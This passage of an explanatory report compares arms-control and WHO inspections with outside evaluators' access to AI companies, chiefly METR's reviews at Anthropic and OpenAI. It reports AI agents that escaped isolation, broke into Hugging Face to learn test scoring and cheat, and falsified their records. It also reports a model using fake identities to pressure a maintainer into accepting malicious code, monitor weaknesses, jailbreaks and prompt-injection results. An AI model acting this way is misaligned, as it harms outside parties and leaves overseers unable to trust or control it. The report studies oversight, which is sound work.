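Privacy is a real concern with medical files, but a hospital can remove names or let outsiders read the records in a closed room. Privacy does not explain why WHO could not have more information about animal sales. China's point about the earlier finding would be more convincing if the wording had not required approval from the team's Chinese members.

Chinese scientists carried out one of the joint study's main recommendations. They tested 43,850 stored samples from 32,484 blood donors in Wuhan and found no antibodies to the virus in samples taken before 2020. This is evidence against a large hidden outbreak in the autumn of 2019, but it cannot exclude a small one, because a few dozen infections in a city of 11 million could easily have included no donors. The original plan was for local and international laboratories to do the testing together.

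### SAGO's report

Tedros turned instead to a standing group, SAGO, which started in 2021 with 27 scientists who serve in a personal capacity. They met 52 times, reviewed published research and heard presentations from Chinese institutions and others, but never had the original raw data from any source.

Their report of 27 June 2025 assesses four explanations. The virus might have passed to people from animals, escaped in a research accident, arrived on imported frozen food, or come from a laboratory where scientists had deliberately altered it. The group found no new evidence for the frozen food explanation, which Chinese officials had promoted. It did not find that the virus's genome favoured deliberate alteration, since the same features can arise in nature.

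That left two main explanations. The group judged that "the weight of available evidence" pointed to animals, though it could not say when, where or how the virus had first infected a person. It could neither rule out nor prove a research accident, because it lacked the information to assess one. These conclusions differ in kind because scientists had studied the animal explanation for five years and found partial support for it, while the records most relevant to a research accident were still in Wuhan.

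WHO (2025) says it asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories, but did not receive them. WHO's advisory group says the requests also covered staff health records at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease control centre. Stored blood and dated symptoms could help to exclude a laboratory accident, though illness among the staff would not prove one.

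SAGO also asked Germany and the United States for information, including the data behind official reports on the virus's origin, but like China they did not provide everything it needed. In January 2025 the CIA had said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one. Two months later German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95%. The two governments may have been protecting sources, as accusers do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they were asking the public to believe a claim when WHO's own experts could not check the evidence for it.

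Carlos Morel, a Brazilian member of the group, resigned two weeks before publication and asked to have his name left off the report. Three members who work at institutions in China, Russia and Cambodia stayed but also took their names off. The remaining 23 signed it. Members who disagreed in 2025 could leave but could not stop the others from publishing, whereas the Chinese side in the 2021 study could hold up a sentence until the other side changed it.

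### What outsiders learned without access

Much of what scientists know about the virus came from material they could study without visiting Wuhan. A Shanghai team led by Zhang Yongzhen published the first full genome on 11 January 2020, without official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". Laboratories abroad used the genome to complete a diagnostic test within days and to start designing vaccines.

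Other evidence came out by accident or through persistence. In 2021 the American biologist Jesse Bloom reconstructed 13 partial virus sequences from early Wuhan patients. The files had been deleted from an American database at the request of the Chinese researchers who submitted them, but copies survived in cloud storage.

That June, researchers published a survey of Wuhan's animal markets that they had begun in 2017 for a study of tick-borne disease. They had recorded more than 47,000 wild animals on sale, including live raccoon dogs, which can catch and spread the COVID-19 virus. Three months earlier, the joint report had found no verified reports of live mammals on sale at the Huanan market around 2019.

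In March 2023 Florence Débarre, a French biologist, noticed raw genetic data in GISAID, an international database of virus sequences. The data came from swabs that Chinese scientists had collected at the Huanan market in early 2020. Débarre and her colleagues downloaded the files and contacted the Chinese team, and the files soon disappeared from view. Some swabs that contained the virus also contained raccoon dog DNA. Tedros said that China should have shared the data three years earlier. The Chinese team published its own analysis that April and stressed that people might have brought the virus into the market.

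The best-known leaked document about a possible laboratory origin of COVID-19 is an American funding proposal. In 2018 a New York research group and the Wuhan Institute of Virology asked a US defence agency to fund work on bat coronaviruses, including inserting a feature that the COVID-19 virus also has. The agency refused. The proposal shows what the scientists were interested in, but not whether anyone later did the work with other funding.

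| Question | What public or leaked material shows | What only access could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the virus's closest relative? | Bats in China and Laos carry viruses 96–97% similar | Whether anyone in Wuhan held a closer one |
| Did the Huanan market sell animals that could carry the virus? | Yes, including raccoon dogs | Which farms supplied them, and whether they were infected |
| Did the outbreak start around the market? | Known early patients lived nearby | Whether doctors missed earlier patients elsewhere |
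| Did researchers become infected at work? | One proposal for relevant experiments | Staff health records, laboratory notebooks and safety reports |

The first row shows how much the inquiry can learn from genomes. The virus has about 30,000 genetic letters, so a relative that is 96.8% similar still differs at roughly 950 of them. Those differences took decades of separate evolution, which rules out all the known bat viruses as the direct source. But comparing published genomes cannot show whether a freezer holds a virus whose genome is unpublished.

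Even a fully cooperative government may now be unable to answer some of these questions. Farmers have long since slaughtered the animals that supplied the market in 2019, and antibodies in the people who raised them have faded. Laboratory notebooks and staff records would last longer, if nobody has destroyed them.

### What the new rules changed

Member states spent the years after 2021 rewriting the regulations and negotiating a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. Neither gives WHO a right of entry.

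The United States proposed stricter rules on access in January 2022. A state would have had 48 hours to accept or reject WHO's offer of help, and would have had to make reasonable efforts to give experts short-term access to relevant sites or explain why it refused. Even these rules would have left the decision with the host, and they did not survive the negotiations.

The amendments that WHO's members adopted in June 2024 changed the rules on access mostly by replacing a few verbs. When a state turns down an offer of collaboration and the risk is great enough, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other states, whereas the earlier wording was "may". A state "should" also consult WHO about events that it does not have to notify. The list of details that a state is to send after a notification still does not mention genetic sequences. The amendments also created a new top level of alarm,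 the "pandemic emergency", which adds urgency but does not give WHO any powers of inspection.

The first of these changes could make some difference, because a Director-General who exposes a government's silence can now point to an instruction from the member states, and the decision will look less personal. But "should" is weaker than "shall", and WHO must still take account of the views of the state that refused.

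A party can reject amendments and stay under the older text. Germany did so in July 2025 and reversed its decision the following February, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2026), which also records rejections by Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia in March. After Germany's reversal, the amendments were in force for 184 of the 197 parties, according to Shideed and Barragán Montes in *Update from the World Health Organization*. China was among the 184, but the United States, Argentina, Brazil, Israel and Italy were not.

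The US government announced its rejection of the updated global health regulations in *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy* (Kennedy and Rubio, 2025), and the health department claimed that the regulations would let WHO order lockdowns. The fact-check *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) quotes legal and health experts who called this "entirely untrue". The United States left WHO in January 2026.

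Similar fears shaped the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, adopted on 20 May 2025. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* notes that the United States took no part in the final negotiations. According to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, one clause denies WHO any authority to direct national laws or to require states to take specific actions. That clause would prevent a WHO inspector from demanding to see a laboratory.

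The agreement does cover access to the pathogens themselves. Countries that find a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return would get a share of the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from them. Poorer countries insist on getting that share. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories in 2007 after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford.

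Members left the terms of this exchange to an annex that they have not been able to agree on. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African governments want samples and data to stay with the countries or regions that collected them. Manufacturers would get access only after accepting a data agreement and signing a contract with WHO to share the benefits. Some negotiators reply that companies can often get the sequences elsewhere. Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean region, answered in November that such access was no substitute for lawful and traceable access, and that countries share more readily "when they can see what comes back".

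In May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators more time, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) lists May 2027 as the new target for adoption. Governments cannot sign the agreement before then, and 60 of them must ratify it before it takes effect. In the adopting resolution, WHO (2025) only urges states to follow the relevant provisions "on a voluntary basis" if a pandemic emergency comes first.

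## AI developers: what outside evaluators have been shown

Governments have promised to report dangerous outbreaks to WHO, but AI companies have no comparable duty to report to any international body. Much of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from evaluators whom the companies invited.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has made some of the most thorough visits to AI developers. In 2026 its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI. At both companies they learned things they could not have learned from outside, but each company could remove confidential information from what METR published. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models by agreement, while the European Commission has a legal right to demand access.

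### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. If a company's models help to build their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot see how much other models helped to build it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, the use of AI and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

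The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

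METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would put the pace without AI's contribution at about 1.2 times the earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

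Benchmark scores alone could have shown that the models were improving faster. To judge why, METR needed the compute figures and the interviews.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the publication terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that the company had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

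Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still list the main kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods, as opposed to more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is one of the most worrying findings, but readers cannot check it because the details about bottlenecks are missing. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure about it. Another team with the same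 access might therefore have reached a noticeably different estimate.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. A better training method is worth less once competitors know it, and publishing one could speed up the race that worries the evaluators. But this reason could justify removing almost any good evidence on the subject, because a rival may be able to use an explanation of why research has become faster to speed up its own. The public has to trust that Anthropic removed no more than it needed to. METR is in a better position to judge, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

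Anthropic also cancelled part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR could tell the public about the cancellation but has no figure to publish.

A company can let outsiders study its internal systems without requiring heavy redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. METR stated that, except where noted in the text, none of the four companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. The subject probably helped, since evidence about an agent's misbehaviour is usually less useful to a competitor than evidence about training methods.

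### Two versions of a risk report

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of the risks from its models. These assessments resemble the declarations that states send to inspectors. METR has reviewed several of them, not always favourably.

METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also used internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this private evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out of the report.

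METR was able to compare the public version of the August report with a private one. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

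The public sentence was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, and someone checking only whether it was correct would have found nothing wrong. But it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disputes whether the models were still below Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk, because METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed it. Someone who had read only the public version of the report would have struggled to reach both judgements.

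### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation at OpenAI covered a single incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the investigators were supposed to stay for two days, but OpenAI asked them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a particular message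 board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

METR then checked whether anything was missing by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had said that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to contradict this.

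The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible. Agents also tried to falsify their own records, and METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries, all of them in small experiments.

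OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry. The period ran from 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the material dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune (2026) describes the request as covering only 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards, the origin of the behaviour in training, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. METR could reconstruct one week in detail but could not say how typical it was, much as the British and American visitors to Berdsk could inspect one plant but not the neighbouring buildings.

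The terms at the two companies differed in several ways.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | Three people, six days on site |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up research | Seven agreed questions about one incident |
| Main evidence | Internal data on research and the private risk report | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages |
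| Contact with staff | About 15 interviews | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Not available | The planned check on computing power | The main model, and records of later events |
| Redactions | Most of the most informative evidence | Nothing important beyond what METR noted |

METR had far more time at Anthropic, but the public can examine more of the evidence from OpenAI. The published investigation quotes the agents' reasoning, though OpenAI allowed only thirty direct extracts and METR had to paraphrase others.

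The investigators had broad access to the transcripts but could not read most of them, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. METR gave much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, and spot-checked their work. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR caught its analysis agents making mistakes and sometimes adopting the attackers' point of view. It noticed no lies but was not confident it would have detected them.

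The investigators could not run the research model that powered most of the attackers. OpenAI said it had encrypted and deactivated the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder, METR believes a thorough investigation requires running every model involved and recreating the behaviour in similar situations. Investigators would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for earlier incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts.

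METR acknowledges that it felt pressure to be tactful, because a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings. Some readers blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted outside investigators to have powers closer to those of American air crash investigators, who do not need an airline's invitation.

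Voluntary access may also end before anyone checks the fixes. In a separate three-week exercise, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified the fixes.

### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government offices, but neither was created with the legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so they too have relied on companies to give them access voluntarily. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes" and changed their names in 2025.

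In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. It did not publish the agreements. Later that year, it and the UK AI Safety Institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for their capabilities in biology, hacking and software development, and published technical reports. They also tested Claude's safeguards and found that publicly known jailbreaks usually got around them.

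Government testers can find faults that a company has missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Under some conditions, an attacker could have combined them with other methods to take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. It also gave the British institute non-public versions of its models and safeguards, which makes it possible to test one layer of protection at a time.

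Companies have not always given evaluators access before releasing a model. Politico reported in April 2024 that the British institute had been unable to test most leading models before release, despite what the government had presented as a promise from the companies at a summit five months earlier. Google let the institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025, as the company later acknowledged to Time. Testing after release can still uncover weaknesses, but it cannot inform the decision to release the model. The companies and the government had also left the meaning of the promise open to dispute, much as the Paris Call does not specify when evaluation is "appropriate".

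The British institute was still testing Anthropic's models in 2026. Bot Mutiny relays Anthropic's account that during one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub, a code-sharing site, into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Evaluators of powerful agents evidently need their own secure test environments as well as access to the model.

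The national institutes also draw on private evaluators. METR lists the British institute as a partner and belongs to a consortium set up by the American one. The same few specialists can therefore take part in several supposedly separate checks, so agreement between those checks is weaker confirmation than it might seem.

### Chinese models without an invitation

Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce answers. Anyone with enough computing power can download them and run the model privately. The developer does not have to consent and may never find out.

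In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks and found that the best American model did better on almost all of them. The gap was larger on security. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were handling.

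Sceptics can download the same weights that CAISI tested and run other tests. They might suspect CAISI of choosing tests that made a competitor look bad, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. METR tested DeepSeek models independently in 2025 and judged that they could work alone about as well as the leading models of late 2024. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's work at Anthropic in the same way.

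A company also cannot withdraw access to weights that others have already copied. DeepSeek, for example, cannot stop a laboratory from running a model it downloaded last year, whereas Iran could remove the IAEA's cameras.

The weights reveal only what a finished model does, not what data the company trained it on, whether a stronger model is running inside the company, or how staff use it. Testers may also miss an ability because they did not find the right prompts or tools to bring it out. The method works only as long as the developer keeps publishing weights. If a Chinese company kept its best model private, CAISI would have no more access than any paying customer, unless the company or the Chinese government agreed to more.

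### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can demand much of what the British and American institutes have had to request. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and applies to foreign companies that offer them in the EU.

Under Article 91, the Commission may require a developer to supply the technical documentation the Act obliges it to keep, and any further information needed to assess its compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. The Commission may also evaluate a model to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

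Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. The duties on developers of new models began on 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

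The European Commission's powers under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act are compulsory, but narrower than an IAEA inspector's. They cover documents and technical access, with no right to inspect a company's offices. The Act also generally exempts research on a model before the company puts it on the market. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never intended for production, so the Commission might have had trouble demanding access to it. The Commission might also have trouble demanding Anthropic's unpublished research figures, unless it could show that it needed them to assess a model on sale in Europe.

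The Commission must protect trade secrets, so its officials could learn a great deal that the public never hears. The two articles do not require it to announce each request. The Commission will need technical help to use what it receives, and METR already assists its AI Office.

### Secrecy and trust

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wants to show evidence to evaluators without publishing all of it. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to have deep access and then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. In October it said it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and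 was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic argues that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR refuses payment, which fits this standard, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. It valued that use at about $400,000 for the OpenAI investigation alone. A developer can also pressure evaluators without paying them, because it decides whether to invite them again. Evaluators and companies also recruit from the same small field. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

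*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that other researchers, not only independent evaluators, need to see the evidence about risk so that they can argue about it and develop standards. Cotra took part in the OpenAI investigation but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra considers it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.

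Outsiders can trust the IAEA's measurement of uranium without watching, because experts agree on how to weigh it. Experts do not agree on how to measure AI's contribution to research, as the range from 1.1 to 2.9 in METR's own analysis shows, and this is a strong objection to relying on an evaluator's verdict alone. Publishing some details would still be reckless, such as instructions for defeating a safeguard against biological weapons. The argument for secrecy is weaker for summary figures that would reveal little about how to train a model, and a company could often give those as ranges.

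Neither publication nor deeper access fully solves the problem of a dishonest developer. Evaluators who reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks in 2025 praised the company for sharing so much, but acknowledged that their methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

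## What the cases share, where they differ and what partial access can prove

Arms control and health inspectors have worried about dishonest hosts for decades, and their experience gives some idea of when a visit can establish whether a host is being honest. The table compares the main cases. It also includes Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where the UN Security Council imposed inspections on a defeated country, as the sharpest contrast with access by consent.

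| Case | Legal right to enter | Who picks the site | What the host may hide | Cost of refusing | What inspectors learned | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five nuclear-weapon states | Only at selected sites, until the state withdraws them | IAEA, from the host's list | Anything it leaves off the list | Very low | Material at ten facilities is accounted for | Nearly everything else |
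| South Africa, 1991–93 | For nuclear material; weapons sites by invitation | IAEA, with the host's agreement | Foreign suppliers, delivery systems | Continued suspicion and isolation | The bombs were gone and their uranium was under safeguards | Exact past production |
| Iran since 2021 | Yes, at declared sites | IAEA in law, Iran in practice | Little in law; bombed sites in practice | Referral to the Security Council | The size of the declared uranium stock, until June 2025 | Where the uranium is; how many centrifuges exist |
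| Chemical challenge inspection | Yes, anywhere | The accusing state | Secrets, under managed access | An open breach of the treaty | Nothing, because nobody has requested one | Whether it deters |
| Syria under Assad | Yes | OPCW, after negotiation | Little in law; papers, rooms and witnesses in practice | Loss of its vote at the OPCW | The declared stock was gone; traces of undeclared agents | The size and location of the hidden stock |
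| Russian biological sites, 1991–94 | None | The visitors, within agreed limits | Trade secrets, all military sites | Diplomatic friction | Plants had features that their stated work did not need | What the military kept |
| WHO in China, 2020–21 | None | China and WHO together | Patient files, laboratory records | Public criticism | How severe COVID-19 was and how it spread | How it began |
| METR at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | None | The company | Confidential data, anything out of scope | Public criticism | Roughly how fast research was accelerating; how agents carried out an attack | Whatever lay outside the agreed questions |
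| Iraq, 1991–98 | Yes, anywhere | The inspectors | Nothing in law | Sanctions and the threat of force | Most of the banned programmes | Whether anything was left |

### When access taught the most

Inspectors learned most where the host wanted to be believed and had little left to protect, as in South Africa in 1993 and in Syria since Assad fell. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who inspected for the IAEA in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa granted every request to visit a site. It ruled out two subjects in advance: its foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution, and the military systems for delivering the bombs. The inspectors still reached a conclusion, and their work on the weapons themselves took only about 30 person-days in the field.

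Inspectors needed informative evidence as well as a willing host. In South Africa, they could weigh the uranium and compare it with production records. WHO's experts learned so much in February 2020 partly because Chinese hospitals had treated tens of thousands of patients. At the Soviet biological institutes, nearly all the equipment had a lawful use, and the visitors needed defectors to interpret what they saw. Elsewhere, evidence beyond the host's control, such as samples from the victims of Syrian attacks or the first coronavirus genome, made up for much of the missing access.

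A host may also stop cooperating once it has what it wanted. Libya gave up a secret nuclear programme in late 2003 and showed inspectors around. Kelley writes that its cooperation ended quickly after the United States and Britain declared themselves satisfied and it received sanctions relief. South Africa's government, by contrast, wanted a lasting reputation, which it could not gain all at once.

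Some cases do not fit this pattern. The United States, Britain and France mostly cooperate with the IAEA, but it learns little about their nuclear programmes because it selects so few sites to inspect. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, yet they had found its outlawed weapons and overseen their destruction by 1997, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq*. Their mandate could only have come from a lost war, and they had outside help. Kelley thinks the IAEA's own team would almost certainly have missed the uranium enrichment plants without American satellite images and specialists.

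In 2002 and 2003 Iraq cooperated fully, and the IAEA correctly documented that no nuclear programme remained. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, which shows that governments can reject a correct finding even when inspectors have had good access.

### What a clean inspection proves

Most inspectorates can visit only some of the sites they are responsible for. How much they can infer from those visits depends on who chose the sites. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

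Suppose a country has 100 sites, 5 of which hide a violation, and inspectors visit 10 at random. They miss the violation only if all five bad sites are among the 90 that nobody visits. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 42%.

Twenty visits would raise the chance to 68%, and reaching 95% would take 45. But if the host draws up the list and leaves off the five bad sites, the chance is zero even if inspectors visit all 95 sites on it.

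The same difference affects how much evidence a clean result provides. If an analyst initially thinks the country is equally likely to have five such sites or none, ten clean visits to sites drawn from all 100 should lower the estimated chance of a violation to about 37%. Ten clean visits to sites from the host's list should leave it at 50%, because those visits would have been clean either way.

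Inspectors must also recognise a violation when they see it. If they reach a bad site but notice the violation only half the time, ten random visits have a 23% chance of exposing a violation instead of 42%. Recognising violations is the usual difficulty at biological sites, and managed access can make it harder elsewhere if the host covers the equipment that would reveal the violation.

Outside information can more than make up for partial access. If a defector narrows the search to 20 sites that include all five bad ones, inspectors who visit ten of those 20 at random have a 98% chance of reaching at least one bad site.

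### What a refusal proves

How much suspicion a host deserves for refusing inspection depends on how often innocent hosts also refuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of 1,000 hosts are violators and that 90% of violators refuse. Then 90 of the 100 violators refuse.

If honest hosts refuse 40% of the time, they add 360 refusals. Violators then account for 90 of the 450 refusals, so a refusal raises the chance of a violation from 10% to 20%. If honest hosts refuse 5% of the time, they add 45 refusals. Violators then account for 90 of 135, and a refusal raises the chance to about 67%.

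A host's consent is also evidence of whether it is complying. In the first version, only 10 of the 550 hosts that accept are violators, less than 2%. But violators may learn that they can clean up before a visit, as the Soviet institutes did. If half of the violators accept, they make up 8.5% of the hosts that accept and 12% of those that refuse, so either answer leaves the estimate close to the original 10%.

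Honest hosts can have good reasons to refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections often reveal more than whether a state is cheating. A rival may also learn where to bomb or how weak the host's forces are. In their mathematical model, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it, and a deal lasts only if cheating is likely enough to be detected and the cheater would lose enough if caught.

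For example, suppose a secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding each year, and success would reveal it. If it has not yet succeeded, spies have a 30% chance of detecting it. The yearly chance of exposure is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. If inspections raised the chance of detection from 30% to 90%, the chance of exposure would rise to 91%. But if inspections also made the host much easier to attack, the host might be safer with no deal. Where this danger grows quickly with access, no level of inspection can satisfy both sides.

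Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in negotiations between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage, without inspections.

They also use it to explain why Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it no longer had banned weapons to hide. On their account, Iraq expected the United States to use those inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) adds that Iraq's leaders saw no good option, because both admitting more about past weapons and continuing to deny them made relief from sanctions unlikely. According to TIME's summary of a CIA review, American analysts believed Saddam was still lying about weapons because he had lied before. In terms of the calculation,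 the analysts put the rate of innocent refusals far too low.

Suspicion is sometimes justified, however. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection, which the IAEA can request outside its routine visits, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. Kelley counts only one other attempt at a special inspection, in Romania in 1992, where the government had admitted its violations and invited the agency. He thinks the IAEA has in practice lost the right to special inspections by hardly ever using it. Critics feared the same would happen to the challenge inspection.

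A legal duty to admit inspectors therefore has some value even when nobody can enforce it, because it gives honest states more reason to comply and so makes a refusal stronger evidence of wrongdoing. Iran's refusals are less incriminating because the country has been bombed twice, and an innocent government might also hide its uranium from another attack. Anthropic's decision to cancel METR's check on its computing power is weaker evidence still, because the company had no duty to allow the check and an honest company might easily have changed its mind.

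### Why silence does not always mean the worst

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published a more optimistic argument, that almost everyone will disclose without a legal duty because an audience will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument and starts its explanation with the firm that has the best news, and so the most to gain by speaking.

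In another invented example, five companies have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own score and can prove it. If all five stay silent, the public assumes that each has the average score of 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 publish theirs. The public now knows that the remaining three average 2, so the company with 3 publishes too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the company with 2 also publishes. Only the company with 1 stays silent, and the public can work out its score.

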